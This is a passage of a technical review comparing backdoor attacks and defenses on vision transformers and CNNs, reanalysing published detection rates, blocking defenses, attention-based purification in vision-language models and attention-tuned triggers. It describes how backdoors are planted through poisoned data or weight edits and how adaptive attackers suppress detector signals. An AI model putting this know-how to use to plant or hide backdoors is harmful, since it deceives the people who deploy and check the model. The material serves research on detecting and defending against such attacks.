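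False alarms matter a lot when triggers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures carry a trigger, the detector on the CIFAR-10 ViT catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 50 clean pictures. On the TinyImageNet ViT, it catches 96 and wrongly flags about 3,500. Doan and colleagues summarize the false-alarm rate on ViTs as under 3%, but on TinyImageNet it is about 35%. On that dataset, the ViT is also only modestly ahead of ResNet-18, which has a true-positive rate 3 points higher and a true-negative rate 8 points lower.

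The low values on TinyImageNet are also hard to reconcile with the thresholds. At most 10% of the calibration images lie above the 90th percentile of F_d and at most 10% below the 10th percentile of F_s, so at least 80% of similar clean images should pass both tests. Only 64.8% do for the ViT and 20.5% for VGG11. Either the test images differed a lot from the calibration images, or these runs used other thresholds.

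The ReFool results, again with TPR first, were:

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 83.2 | 66.8 / 81.5 | 18.0 / 82.8 | 48.9 / 89.3 | 79.1 / 66.9 |
| GTSRB | 84.1 / 95.6 | 83.6 / 93.6 | 80.0 / 98.5 | 80.2 / 96.6 | 83.3 / 92.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9 / 87.7 | 85.3 / 85.0 | 69.9 / 97.1 | 12.0 / 96.0 | 5.1 / 98.9 |

With the distributed trigger, the transformers' advantage is in the TPR instead. The difference is largest on TinyImageNet, where the detector misses nearly all triggered images on ResNet-18 and BiT. On GTSRB, all five networks have similar TPRs. The detector does reasonably well with VGG11 on TinyImageNet but very badly on CIFAR-10, so the TPR varies as much among CNNs as it does between CNNs and transformers.

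A TPR of 12% with a TNR of 96% may partly reflect a threshold that was too strict for that network. Doan and colleagues don't report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on any threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one.

### Filtering the training data

A defender who has no clean images for calibration can use the same counts to clean a poisoned training set. Doan and colleagues trained each network on the poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to flag suspicious training images, deleted them and trained again. They used very strict settings, k_d = 0 and k_s = T, which keep an image only if no drop changes its class and every shuffle does.

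For a patch attack, this filter brought the ASR down to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, roughly what a network would score by chance with 10 or 200 classes. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at 15.8%. The architectures differed mainly in clean accuracy. The change from the poisoned network to the retrained one, in percentage points, was:

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
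|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| GTSRB | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| TinyImageNet | −0.9 | +1.0 | −3.9 | −8.7 |

Doan and colleagues attribute the CNNs' losses to the clean images that the filter deleted by mistake, but they don't say how many it deleted for each network. The filter could have deleted many clean images without reducing the ViT's accuracy, since a transformer pretrained on 14 million images may need only a fraction of CIFAR-10 to learn the task. But BiT had the same pretraining and still lost almost 9 points on TinyImageNet, which suggests that the filter discarded more clean images, or more useful ones, in that case.

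### A disputed test on BadViT

Yuan and colleagues ran PatchDrop against their own attack, BadViT, whose trigger is a one-cell pattern optimized to attract attention. They calibrated the test on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and then applied it to 500 clean and 500 triggered ones. The table gives their "TPR" and "TNR" in percent:

| Share of cells dropped | 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
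| 1% | 70.9 / 70.7 | 98.4 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 99.6 |
| 2% | 49.1 / 47.9 | 85.2 / 86.2 | 89.6 / 88.6 |
| 5% | 23.0 / 25.9 | 37.5 / 40.3 | 35.9 / 38.1 |
| 10% | 12.8 / 15.0 | 12.4 / 17.2 | 15.0 / 17.4 |

Yuan and colleagues call 99.6% for both a failure because, they say, the test flagged almost as many clean images as triggered ones. Under the usual definitions, 99.6% for both would be almost perfect, so their conclusion fits the numbers only if their "TNR" is the share of clean images wrongly flagged. They may have taken this meaning from Doan and colleagues, whose text defines TNR in the usual way but whose figure caption calls it the "clean-sample mis-detection rate".

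The table supports the unusual reading. In all twelve settings the two values are within 5 points of each other, as expected from a detector that can't tell the two kinds of image apart. Under the usual definition, dropping 10% of the cells would have flagged about 85% of the clean images and only 13% of the triggered ones, which would be very strange.

PatchDrop itself was less clearly at fault. One percent of a 14×14 grid is about two cells, so 100 trials would hit a one-cell trigger at least once in only 64% of images, too few to explain a detection rate of 99.6%. A threshold at the 90th percentile would also have kept false alarms near 10%. Yuan and colleagues must have used a different threshold, so low that nearly every image crossed it.

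*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much better result after running the complete detector, with dropping and shuffling, against BadViT on a DeiT-Tiny. The detector caught 90.6% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 18.4% of clean ones, with an AUC of 0.89. The test used Caltech-101, a dataset with about 100 kinds of object, which should be easier than ImageNet because a model has fewer similar classes to switch between when cells are dropped. Patch processing can therefore detect BadViT's trigger in at least one setting, though the false alarms would be a nuisance in practice.

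### Blending in other images

An older test, *STRIP* (2019), mixes other pictures into the input instead of removing parts of it. For each mixture, the defender computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when the model is confident. The model should be uncertain about the mixtures if the input is clean, but should still confidently predict the target class if the input contains the trigger. Like PatchShuffle and unlike PatchDrop, STRIP therefore flags images whose predictions are too stable.

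STRIP doesn't always work. *MISA* (2021) presents backdoored models for traffic signs and for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) in which the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. In one case the triggered images had higher entropy than the clean ones, the reverse of what STRIP relies on. Adding two pictures gives a result unlike anything in the training data, so the model may not respond to the trigger, or may predict a class that is neither the attacker's nor that of either picture.

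For a ViT and a patch trigger t that fills one cell, a comparison of the tokens shows what blending does differently. Leaving aside pixels that exceed the maximum brightness, adding a picture whose content in that cell is x_j turns the token E t + e_j into

E t + E x_j + e_j

where E is again the embedding matrix and e_j the position code. Blending therefore mixes a random picture into the trigger's own token. Shuffling on the model's grid keeps E t as it was and replaces e_j with another position code. Dropping either leaves the token untouched or removes the trigger completely, so its outcome is easier to interpret.

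An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. In the adaptive attack that *STRIP* describes, the attacker poisons 600 training images and mixes each of them with 10 random clean ones before training. The backdoor still works, and triggered images have about the same entropy as clean ones. However, the attack also makes the entropy of clean images unusually high, which could warn the defender that someone has tampered with the model.

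### Masking cells one by one

PatchDrop starts again from the full picture in every trial. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group that wrote *DetectViT*, masks the picture cumulatively. It divides the picture into 256 cells and masks them one after another in random order until three quarters are gone. It then examines how the model's embedding (its final feature vector) changed as the cells were masked.

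A clean picture's embedding should change gradually as more of the picture is masked. If a trigger dominates the embedding, the embedding should hardly change while the trigger is visible, then jump when too much of the trigger is masked. To find this jump, BackdoorIDS measures the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant s to get a radius. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of one another. If it finds more than one group, the detector flags the picture.

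The method needs no clean images or class labels, so it also works on models that write captions. But it needs some tuning. Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for small ResNets and to 50 for large pretrained models. Grid size also affects detection. On a backdoored CLIP model with a ViT, using an 8×8 grid instead of 16×16 lowered the false-alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered the true-positive rate from 95.8% to 86.4%.

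Stopping at three quarters puts a limit on how well this can work for tiny triggers. A trigger inside a single cell never gets masked in 25% of the sequences, so it should escape detection about that often. BadViT's trigger comes close to this case. It is a 16-pixel square in the top-left corner, and on a grid of 14-pixel cells the corner cell alone contains 77% of its pixels. In *DetectViT*, BackdoorIDS caught 80.8% of BadViT's triggered images, not far from the 75% that one would predict if everything depended on masking that one cell. (This assumes that the group kept the default grid.)

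### Results on both architectures

The two papers together give results for three patch attacks on both a ResNet and a ViT. BadCLIP uses an optimized 32-pixel patch in the center of the image to attack CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. BadEncoder plants a backdoor in an encoder trained without labels, before the victim adds a classifier. DRUPE does the same but also makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. The table gives TPR and false-alarm rate, in percent:

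| Attack and network | Patch processing | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 83.0 / 26.8 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| BadEncoder, ViT-Tiny | 85.4 / 21.6 | 96.0 / 17.1 |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| DRUPE, ViT-Tiny | 76.0 / 23.7 | 95.1 / 22.1 |

BadCLIP gives the closest comparison because the attack, trigger and test images are the same for both networks. Patch processing detects 20 percentage points more of the triggered images on the ViT than on the CNN, with slightly fewer false alarms. Huang and colleagues conclude that manipulating patches is less effective in CNNs. With BackdoorIDS the difference is only 3 points, so a detector that removes cells need not perform badly on a CNN. Using the embedding instead of counting changed labels may help, because a CNN's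 labels on clean images are very unstable when cells are missing.

With BadEncoder and DRUPE, patch processing is only about 1 point better on the ViT than on the ResNet. In the ResNet tests, the trigger was a 10×10-pixel white square on a 32×32-pixel image, covering almost a tenth of it. The square touches nine cells of an 8×8 grid, so dropping six cells at random would hit at least one of the nine in 61% of trials. A trigger of this size may be easy to disturb in any architecture. The BadEncoder comparison is also less direct because the ResNet classified house numbers and the ViT classified traffic signs.

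A detector's TPR can understate how well it protects the user, because some of the triggered images it misses do not activate the backdoor. Against the DRUPE attack on ResNet-34, BackdoorIDS missed 109 of 632 triggered images, but only 49% of those activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of the images it caught.

False alarms remain a problem on both architectures. If every flagged image counts as an error, patch processing lowers the clean accuracy of the backdoored CLIP ViT from 61.4% to 45.7% and that of the ResNet-50 from 57.5% to 39.0%. It also lowers the ASR from nearly 100% to 16% on the ViT and 38% on the ResNet. BackdoorIDS lowers it to 4% and 7%, with a similar loss of accuracy. False-alarm rates also vary between tests. When the group tested BackdoorIDS on the same CLIP ViT for *DetectViT*, it wrongly flagged 16.9% of clean images instead of 25.8%.

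Neither detector works against every attack on a ViT. These are further results from *DetectViT*, again with TPR before false alarms:

| Attack on a ViT | Patch processing | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|
| TrojViT (several optimized patches) | 87.6 / 21.4 | 5.0 / 10.8 |
| Low-Frequency (trigger in the image's low frequencies) | 100.0 / 17.1 | 0.0 / 26.0 |
| Optimized blend over the whole image | 88.2 / 20.9 | 45.0 / 12.8 |
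| Label-Consistent (all labels correct) | 0.0 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 25.5 |

BackdoorIDS misses TrojViT because it checks only the embedding, and TrojViT's backdoor is in the classification head that follows. Patch processing uses the final label and catches most TrojViT images, but none of the Label-Consistent ones. To escape both patch processing tests, a triggered image has to keep its predicted class when cells are dropped but change class when they are shuffled. A trigger with several pieces, each tied to its own position, could behave this way.

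These methods are also slow because each image has to pass through the model many times. Patch processing took 0.67 seconds per image on the BadViT model. The detector that *DetectViT* proposes took 0.012 seconds because it uses only the attention weights from one pass over the unaltered image. It measures how similar the heads' attention maps are, because a patch trigger tends to make all heads attend to the same place. It also measures how much the heads differ in how narrowly they focus, which revealed a blended trigger that the first measure missed completely. Its thresholds come from 128 clean images of any kind. On BadViT it caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It needs a CLS token, so it can't be used on a ResNet or on transformers without one, such as Swin.

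## Blocking the region the model attends to

PatchDrop has to blacken many random sets of cells before one covers the trigger, but a defender who knows where the trigger is needs only one black square. Subramanya and colleagues place this square using a map of the regions that most influenced the prediction. This greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on three networks with attention but did little or nothing on three CNNs. The networks with attention were better both at locating the trigger and at classifying an image with a square blacked out.

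### How the defense works

The defense treats every incoming image in the same way:

1. The network classifies the image.
2. The defender computes a saliency map for the predicted class, with GradRollout for networks with attention and Grad-CAM for CNNs.
3. The defender adds up the map's values inside a sliding window and picks the position with the highest total. This favors a compact bright region over a single bright point.
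4. The defender covers that region with a black square, 30×30 pixels in the main experiments.
5. The network classifies the altered image, and the defender uses this second answer.

The method needs no clean images and no retraining, but it doubles the time per image.

In one of the ten attacks, the poisoned ViT-Base classifies pictures of electric locomotives as tiger beetles when a trigger is pasted on them. The map for "tiger beetle" is brightest at the trigger, so the black square covers it, and the model then answers "electric locomotive". On ResNet-50, the brightest region is somewhere else, so the trigger stays visible and the answer is still "tiger beetle". Over the 50 test images for this pair of classes, blocking cut ASR from 84% to 6% on ViT-Base, but ASR rose from 28% to 30% on ResNet-50.

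In a clean picture of a locomotive, the map for "electric locomotive" presumably peaks on part of the train. The blocking square hides only 1.8% of the image, and the model can usually recognize the train from what remains. ViT-Base's accuracy on these clean pictures was 88% before blocking and 92% after. Blocking reduced accuracy more for other classes. Accuracy on unicycles fell from 92% to 70%, perhaps because a unicycle has few distinctive parts.

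### Results on six networks

Subramanya and colleagues tested the defense on the Hidden Trigger attack, with these results in percent:

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| CaiT | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
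| ResNet-18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |

Without a defense, ViT-Base was much easier to attack than ResNet-50, but with blocking, its attack success rate (ASR) was less than half of ResNet-50's. Blocking lowered ASR on ViT-Base for all ten class pairs, by between 20 and 78 points. The small increases on the ResNets were well within the variation between pairs.

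Blocking also restores the correct label in most cases. Subramanya et al. (2022) report that ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly without the defense and 66% with it. With the defense on, its accuracy on clean images of the same classes was 7 points higher.

The test does not show whether blocking would work on a CNN attacked with BadNets, where the network is trained on images containing the trigger. *Februus* used Grad-CAM to find and remove such triggers in CNNs. The table therefore shows a large difference between architectures for one attack on frozen backbones, which may not hold for every patch trigger.

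### Finding the trigger and tolerating the hole

Let p be the ASR without a defense, h the share of successful attacks that blocking stops, and b the share of failed attacks that it turns into successes. The ASR after blocking is then

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b

If b is zero, h is 73% for ViT-Base and about 62% for CaiT and PatchConv. For ResNet-50, h must be close to zero or b must be large enough to cancel it out.

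The results for individual class pairs suggest how b can become large. When the attack tried to make ResNet-50 classify mountain bikes as iPods, blocking raised the ASR from 42% to 62% and cut accuracy on clean images of mountain bikes from 74% to 38%. The square probably covered part of the bike but not the trigger, which removed evidence for the correct class but not for the target class.

Clean accuracy is a better measure of tolerance, since clean images have no trigger. The same small square lowered clean accuracy by 2 points for ViT-Base and by 10 to 13 points for the CNNs. But the drop also depends on how precisely the map locates the most informative region, since blocking that region does more damage to a clean image. That may be why CaiT, whose maps overlapped most with the trigger, lost 7.5 points.

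This defense requires a network that can both locate the trigger and classify an image correctly when a square covers part of it. If the network located the trigger perfectly but classified covered images badly, its ASR would fall but it would often give a wrong answer. With the opposite weakness, it would keep both its clean accuracy and its backdoor. Testing a ResNet with the square placed over the trigger's true position would separate the two effects. If ASR collapsed, the remaining errors would measure how badly the ResNet classifies covered images.

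PatchConv, a CNN with attention only at the end, complicates a simple contrast between transformers and CNNs. Blocking lowered its clean accuracy by only 4 points and stopped about as large a share of attacks as on CaiT, so a convolutional trunk evidently doesn't rule out either result. PatchConv's training may have helped, since Subramanya and colleagues mention that the transformer-type networks shared an augmentation strategy that the CNNs did not necessarily use.

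### Why a transformer can leave tokens out

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a problem with removing part of an image before giving it to a CNN. A 3×3 filter needs nine values at every position, so the removed pixels must be replaced with something, such as black, and the network processes the replacement as part of the image. In an example reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm with various squares missing as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A small ViT's prediction either stayed the same or was reasonable for what was still visible.

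A transformer doesn't need replacement pixels for a blocked region, because the region's tokens can be deleted. It computes queries, keys and values for each token separately, and the attention formula works for any number of tokens. Deleting 9 of the 197 tokens leaves 188, and the softmax divides the attention among those. Each token already includes its position code, so the remaining tokens still carry information about where they came from. A patch painted black would still produce a token that can receive attention and pass on its content.

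*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast. ViTs still classified the paper's masked example images correctly when the masked tokens were left out, while ResNet-50 assigned the images to plausible but wrong classes.

The standard blocking defense doesn't use this ability. It paints a black square for every network, so ViT-Base's small loss of accuracy shows that the model also tolerates black pixels well.

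### Training with missing regions

Subramanya and colleagues tried to reduce the cost on clean images by blocking during training too. They computed a map for each training image and replaced the most important 30×30 region with black, so that the network had to use more of the picture. In a second version, they dropped the tokens for that region instead. The table gives accuracy on clean images of the source class and ASR, in percent:

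| Training of ViT-Base | Accuracy before defense | Accuracy after | ASR before defense | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 73.2 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| Black squares | 79.8 | 76.4 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Dropped tokens | 88.3 | 82.7 | 42.0 | 8.0 |

Training with dropped tokens lowered ASR even without the test-time defense. Subramanya and colleagues see this as regularization, since the network learns not to rely on any one small region.

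The 11-point gain in accuracy is doubtful, however. With ten class pairs and 50 images per pair, every average must be a multiple of 0.2 points, but the exact accuracies for the network trained with dropped tokens are 88.33% and 82.67%, which would fit six pairs. The ordinary ViT-Base also averages exactly 88.33% on its six most accurate source classes, so the gain may come entirely from the choice of classes. If those were the six pairs, the security benefit would be real and larger than it looks, because blocking reduced ASR on them from 70% to 16% for the ordinary network, compared with 42% to 8% for the network trained with dropped tokens.

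Neither training with black squares nor training with dropped tokens did much to reduce the accuracy lost to blocking. The defense lowered source accuracy by 4.2 points after ordinary training, 3.4 after training with black squares and 5.7 after training with dropped tokens.

### Trigger size and spread

The defender has to guess how large the trigger is. Subramanya and colleagues varied the black square from 10 to 70 pixels per side against their 30-pixel trigger. ASR was lowest when the sizes matched, but every size lowered it compared with no defense, even the 10-pixel square, which can cover at most a ninth of the trigger. Accuracy on clean images changed little.

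It is less obvious why squares larger than the trigger did worse. One possible reason is that a larger window favors large objects, if the window in step 3 grows with the square. Suppose that each trigger pixel has a value of 5 on the map, each pixel of a large object has a value of 1, and the background has a value of 0. The values in a 30-by-30-pixel window add up to 4,500 on the trigger and 900 on the object. In a 70-by-70-pixel window, they still add up to 4,500 around the trigger but reach 4,900 on the object, so the square moves to the object.

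A single square can't cover a distributed trigger. With WaNet, blocking the brightest region lowered ViT-Base's ASR only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%. If this test also used ten pairs of 50 images, the difference between the brightest and a random region is 18 images out of 500. The warp may have mattered somewhat more in the brightest region, but blocking that region left most of the backdoor's effect.

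### Independent tests

Two papers that propose new attacks also tested the blocking defense. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) used DeiT-Small and ImageNet, with a trigger made of separate 16-pixel patches. When the image contained only as many trigger patches as the backdoor needed, the black square overlapped one of them in about 86% of images. ASR fell from 98.3% to 14.4%, almost exactly the share of images in which the square missed. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

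This is good evidence that localization determines how well blocking works on a transformer. However, the attack edits attention weights directly, which may make its patches unusually easy to find. When the image contained a spare patch, ASR stayed at 98.8% after one was removed.

Liu and colleagues ran the defense on ViTs with four datasets: ImageNet, ten ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ASR that remained after blocking was:

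| Trigger | Lowest of the four datasets | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.6% | 33.6% |
| Hidden Trigger | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| BadViT (optimized to attract attention) | 52.0% | 99.3% |
| TrojViT (several optimized patches) | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' trigger in one cell (trained to attract little attention) | 40.2% | 96.5% |

The BadNets result supports the defense, since ASR was at least 97.8% on all four datasets before blocking. The Hidden Trigger result does not support it, because 72% of triggered ImageNet images still fooled the network after blocking, more than the 61% that Subramanya and colleagues measured on ViT-Base with no defense. The attack must have been stronger in Liu and colleagues' version, and the defense did not offset the difference.

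Blocking surprisingly failed against triggers designed to attract attention, which should be the easiest to find on the map. TrojViT's trigger spans several patches, so one square can't cover it. BadViT's trigger fills only one patch, but an optimized pattern may still work if the square leaves a strip of it visible. Knowing a trigger's approximate location is enough to detect it but may not be enough to disable it.

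Blocking reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of the trigger trained to attract little attention from more than 97% to 61%. A randomly placed square would rarely hit any given cell, so either the map must still have pointed to the trigger in some images, or the square must have disturbed the backdoor without covering the trigger. On ImageNet, however, the defense had almost no effect on this trigger.

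### Removing tokens inside the model

More recent methods use attention weights inside the model instead of painting over pixels. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision transformer turns the picture into tokens, a small adapter translates them, and a language model attends to both these tokens and the words of the question. The attacker retrains only the adapter, on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, so that the trigger makes the model output a fixed sentence.

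Zhang and colleagues found that triggers draw attention away from the question. Their defense, CleanSight, therefore computes a ratio for each attention head in a few middle layers:

S = attention on the picture's tokens / attention on the question's tokens

The method compares these ratios with their usual values on 200 clean examples. If the overall deviation is larger than for 99% of those examples, it removes every image token to which any head gives more than a set share of its attention. It removes a token by adding a large negative number to the token's attention scores, which makes its softmax weight nearly zero in all later layers.

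Across six attacks and four datasets, removing the tokens the model attended to most reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from over 90% to below 5%. This worked on Blended and WaNet too, because the method can remove as many tokens as the trigger affects. Blended needed a lower threshold than the patch triggers because the model's attention was spread over more tokens. Removing 90% of the tokens at random left ASR at 99% to 100%.

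However, the method may remove much more than the trigger. The main model divides a picture into 576 tokens, and the threshold in the main experiments was 0.0001. If one head spread 6% of its attention evenly across the picture, every token would exceed that threshold. When Zhang and colleagues removed tokens from all images instead of only the flagged ones, the score on clean questions fell from 62.6% to about 52.5%. They think the damage is limited because earlier layers have already passed on most of the information needed for the answer. A threshold ten times higher also brought ASR close to zero, so removing fewer tokens is probably enough.

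The *DetectViT* detector of Huang and colleagues also relies on attention weights, but it only flags suspicious images. It measures the similarity of the heads' attention maps and the variation in how narrowly the heads focus. In a test on a captioning model, the variation score alone caught 96% of images with a blended trigger.

Both groups then tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep these signals normal. This mostly failed against CleanSight. ASR after the defense was 0% for BadNets and Blended and at most 7.4% for SSBA. But these attackers could retrain only the adapter, which limits how far they can change the model's attention.

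Huang and colleagues considered attackers who could change the vision encoder. When these attackers suppressed both signals, BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 15%. BadViT kept its ASR of 100%, but the model's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41%, and the detector still caught every triggered image. With the blended trigger, suppressing only the variation score lowered ASR from 99% to 35%, and the detector then caught no triggered images. An attacker willing to accept a 35% success rate could therefore avoid detection.

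Huang and colleagues conclude that a ViT backdoor can't hide these signals without destroying the attack. Liu and colleagues' trigger gives some reason for doubt, because its ASR was above 97% while the average attention maps looked almost the same as for clean images. Averaging over heads could still hide differences, so running *DetectViT*'s detector on that trigger would help test the claim.

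## Attacks designed around patches and attention

Several attacks on transformers tune the trigger's pixels to draw as much attention as possible, instead of using a plain white square. Others try to leave the attention map unchanged. These should fail if a backdoor requires concentrated attention. If concentrated attention only helps, they should still work, but may need more poisoned data or more control over training.

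### Triggers that draw attention

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *DBIA*, considered an attacker who has a trained transformer but none of its training data. They used unrelated pictures instead, such as 2,000 CIFAR-10 images for a model trained on ImageNet. On these pictures they tuned a 48×48 trigger to minimize

Σₙ (M(x′ₙ) − M*)²

where x′ₙ is the n-th picture with the trigger, M is the last block's attention map, and M* is a map with 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They then adjusted at most 6% of the model's weights to link the trigger to the target class. The attention ratio in the table is the attention on the trigger divided by the attention on the background, before any weights changed:

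| Dataset and network | Attention ratio | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy | Time to plant the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 7.2 | 79.3% | 2.2 points | 449 s |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 15.2 | 97.4% | 1.2 points | 16 s |
| ImageNet, Swin | 1.4 | 98.2% | 1.3 points | 60 s |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 4.7 | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 157 s |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT | 18.5 | 99.9% | 1.7 points | 4 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 1.8 | 73.4% | 2.9 points | 195 s |

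If the attention ratio compares total amounts, the DeiT trained on ImageNet gave 94% of its attention to a trigger that covers under 5% of the picture. Lv and colleagues think this is why its backdoor took only 16 seconds to plant. Swin is an exception, with the lowest ratio on ImageNet but the highest attack success rate (ASR). Its ratio comes from the last block's raw attention, while the others come from attention rollout, so the ratios may not be comparable.

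Yuan and colleagues confined their BadViT trigger to a single grid cell, k, and tuned it to attract attention in every layer. The objective is

maximize Σₗ Aₖˡ, where Aₖˡ = (1/K) Σⱼ aⱼₖˡ

Here aⱼₖˡ is the attention from cell j to cell k in layer l, and K is the number of cells. With attention spread evenly over 196 cells, each Aₖˡ is 0.5%. The objective doesn't involve the target class, and clean models assigned at most 0.02% of the triggered images to that class. The trigger's link to that class must therefore come from the poisoned training.

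After one epoch with 10% of the images poisoned, ASR was 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three sizes of LeViT, a hybrid that starts with convolutions. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point on the DeiTs and by about 1.2 to 1.5 points on the LeViTs. On DeiT-Tiny, ASR was still 95.3% with 0.2% of the images poisoned, whereas a white-square trigger had failed at 1%. Shrinking the trigger to 4×4 pixels, a sixteenth of a cell, left ASR at 99.9%.

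The trigger that Yuan and colleagues had tuned on ImageNet also worked on three smaller datasets. They gave DeiT-Tiny a new last layer and fine-tuned it on these datasets using the same trigger. In one version, they pasted the trigger only onto images of the target class and kept every label correct. ASR was 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and higher on the other two datasets, with what appears to be a tenth of the target class poisoned.

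A simplified attention head shows why attention could make a trigger easier to learn. Suppose the head outputs Σⱼ aⱼ W xⱼ, where xⱼ is token j, W is the value matrix, and the attention weights aⱼ stay fixed. A training step on a poisoned image changes W in proportion to the trigger's attention weight, aₖ. On the next triggered image, the head multiplies the effect of that change by aₖ again. The trigger's contribution to the output after one step is therefore proportional to

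aₖ² |xₖ|²

Raising the attention from 0.5% to 50% would multiply this contribution by 10,000. The real gain is probably much smaller, because a trigger can also act through other heads and common training algorithms rescale small gradients. But the calculation is consistent with the finding that a trigger that draws attention needs far fewer poisoned images than a white square does.

For a backdoor to activate, though, the network evidently has to recognize the trigger's pattern as well as attend to it. Yuan and colleagues also trained DeiT-Tiny on fainter versions of their trigger. A model trained on the faintest version, which changed pixels by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, responded to it in 98.1% of images but to the full-strength trigger in only 10.9%. A model trained on an intermediate version responded to the full-strength trigger in 95.2%.

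**TrojViT**, an attack by Zheng, Lou and Jiang, also uses a trigger that draws attention, but it plants the backdoor after training by altering a small number of weight bits in the computer's memory. When Liu and colleagues ran it on four datasets, ASR was at least 99.6% and clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point. A strong trigger can apparently control a pretrained transformer's output after only small changes to its weights. However, this trigger changed the images 7 to 15 times as much as a one-cell BadNets trigger, measured by the L2 norm.

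### Would the same tuning help on a CNN?

Yuan and colleagues' main results for the tuned trigger cover only DeiT and LeViT, which both use attention. These results show that tuning makes a trigger easier for a transformer to learn, but not that tuning helps more on a transformer than on a CNN.

Tuning the trigger could, in principle, also help attacks on CNNs. Updates to the weights in a ResNet's last layer are proportional to each channel's average activation, so a patch that strongly activates one channel should need fewer poisoned images. TrojanNN, an older attack, works in a similar way.

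Lv and colleagues tried their method on two CNNs, with Grad-CAM in place of the attention map. ASR reached only 33.7% on ResNet-50 and 33.2% on VGG-19, while clean accuracy fell by 12 and 18 points. They attribute this to CNNs being harder to interpret than transformers. But Grad-CAM multiplies activations by the gradient for one class, so a patch can brighten the map without activating any channel strongly. They report no result for an untuned trigger on either architecture, so it isn't clear how much the tuning contributed.

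Indirect evidence is mixed. Gu, Tresp and Qin's adversarial patches fooled DeiTs more often than ResNets, which suggests that transformers are more sensitive to tuned patches. But Abad and colleagues ran two attacks with computed triggers on CIFAR-100, and both were less successful on a ViT than on CNNs.

A direct test of whether attention explains BadViT's advantage would poison 0.2% of the training images for a DeiT and a matched ResNet, using three triggers of the same size: a white square, random noise and a tuned patch. The attacker would tune the patch for attention on the DeiT and for channel activation on the ResNet. The test needs random noise because a white square may be an unusually hard trigger to learn, since many photographs contain plain white areas. If noise worked as well as the tuned patch, attention would not be the reason for the advantage.

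### How much of the gain comes from attention

Experiments on two other attacks separate the effect of attention from the rest of the trigger's design. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to choose which pixels to change. The attack applies erosion, which replaces a pixel with the darkest value in its neighborhood, to the 40% of pixels with the highest attention gradients. It then blends the result with the original picture and adds a small constant signal. Across three transformers and three datasets, the attack success rate was between 95.1% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points.

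For DeiT-Small on ten ImageNet classes, they compared this choice of pixels with a random one:

| Trigger | ASR, pixels chosen by attention | ASR, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion only | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Erosion and constant signal | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Erosion, constant signal and blending | 94.8% | 90.5% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that choosing pixels by attention works significantly better, but only the last row supports this. The 4-point lead there may not be reliable, because their main results list an ASR of 97.0% for the same network and dataset, 2 points higher than in this table. The constant signal raised ASR by 14 to 19 points whichever pixels they chose. Much of the attack's success therefore seems to come from a faint change over a large part of the picture, which could also work on a CNN, though they didn't test one.

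Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, attacked DeiTs with correctly labeled poison. They tuned a trigger on a separate ViT with two goals. One was to make the last attention layer's output for triggered images resemble its output for images of the target class. The other was to increase the importance of the area around the trigger in a gradient-weighted rollout map. The table gives the ASR for one source class as they added each goal:

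| Dataset | Random trigger | Tuned to resemble the target class | Also tuned to draw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
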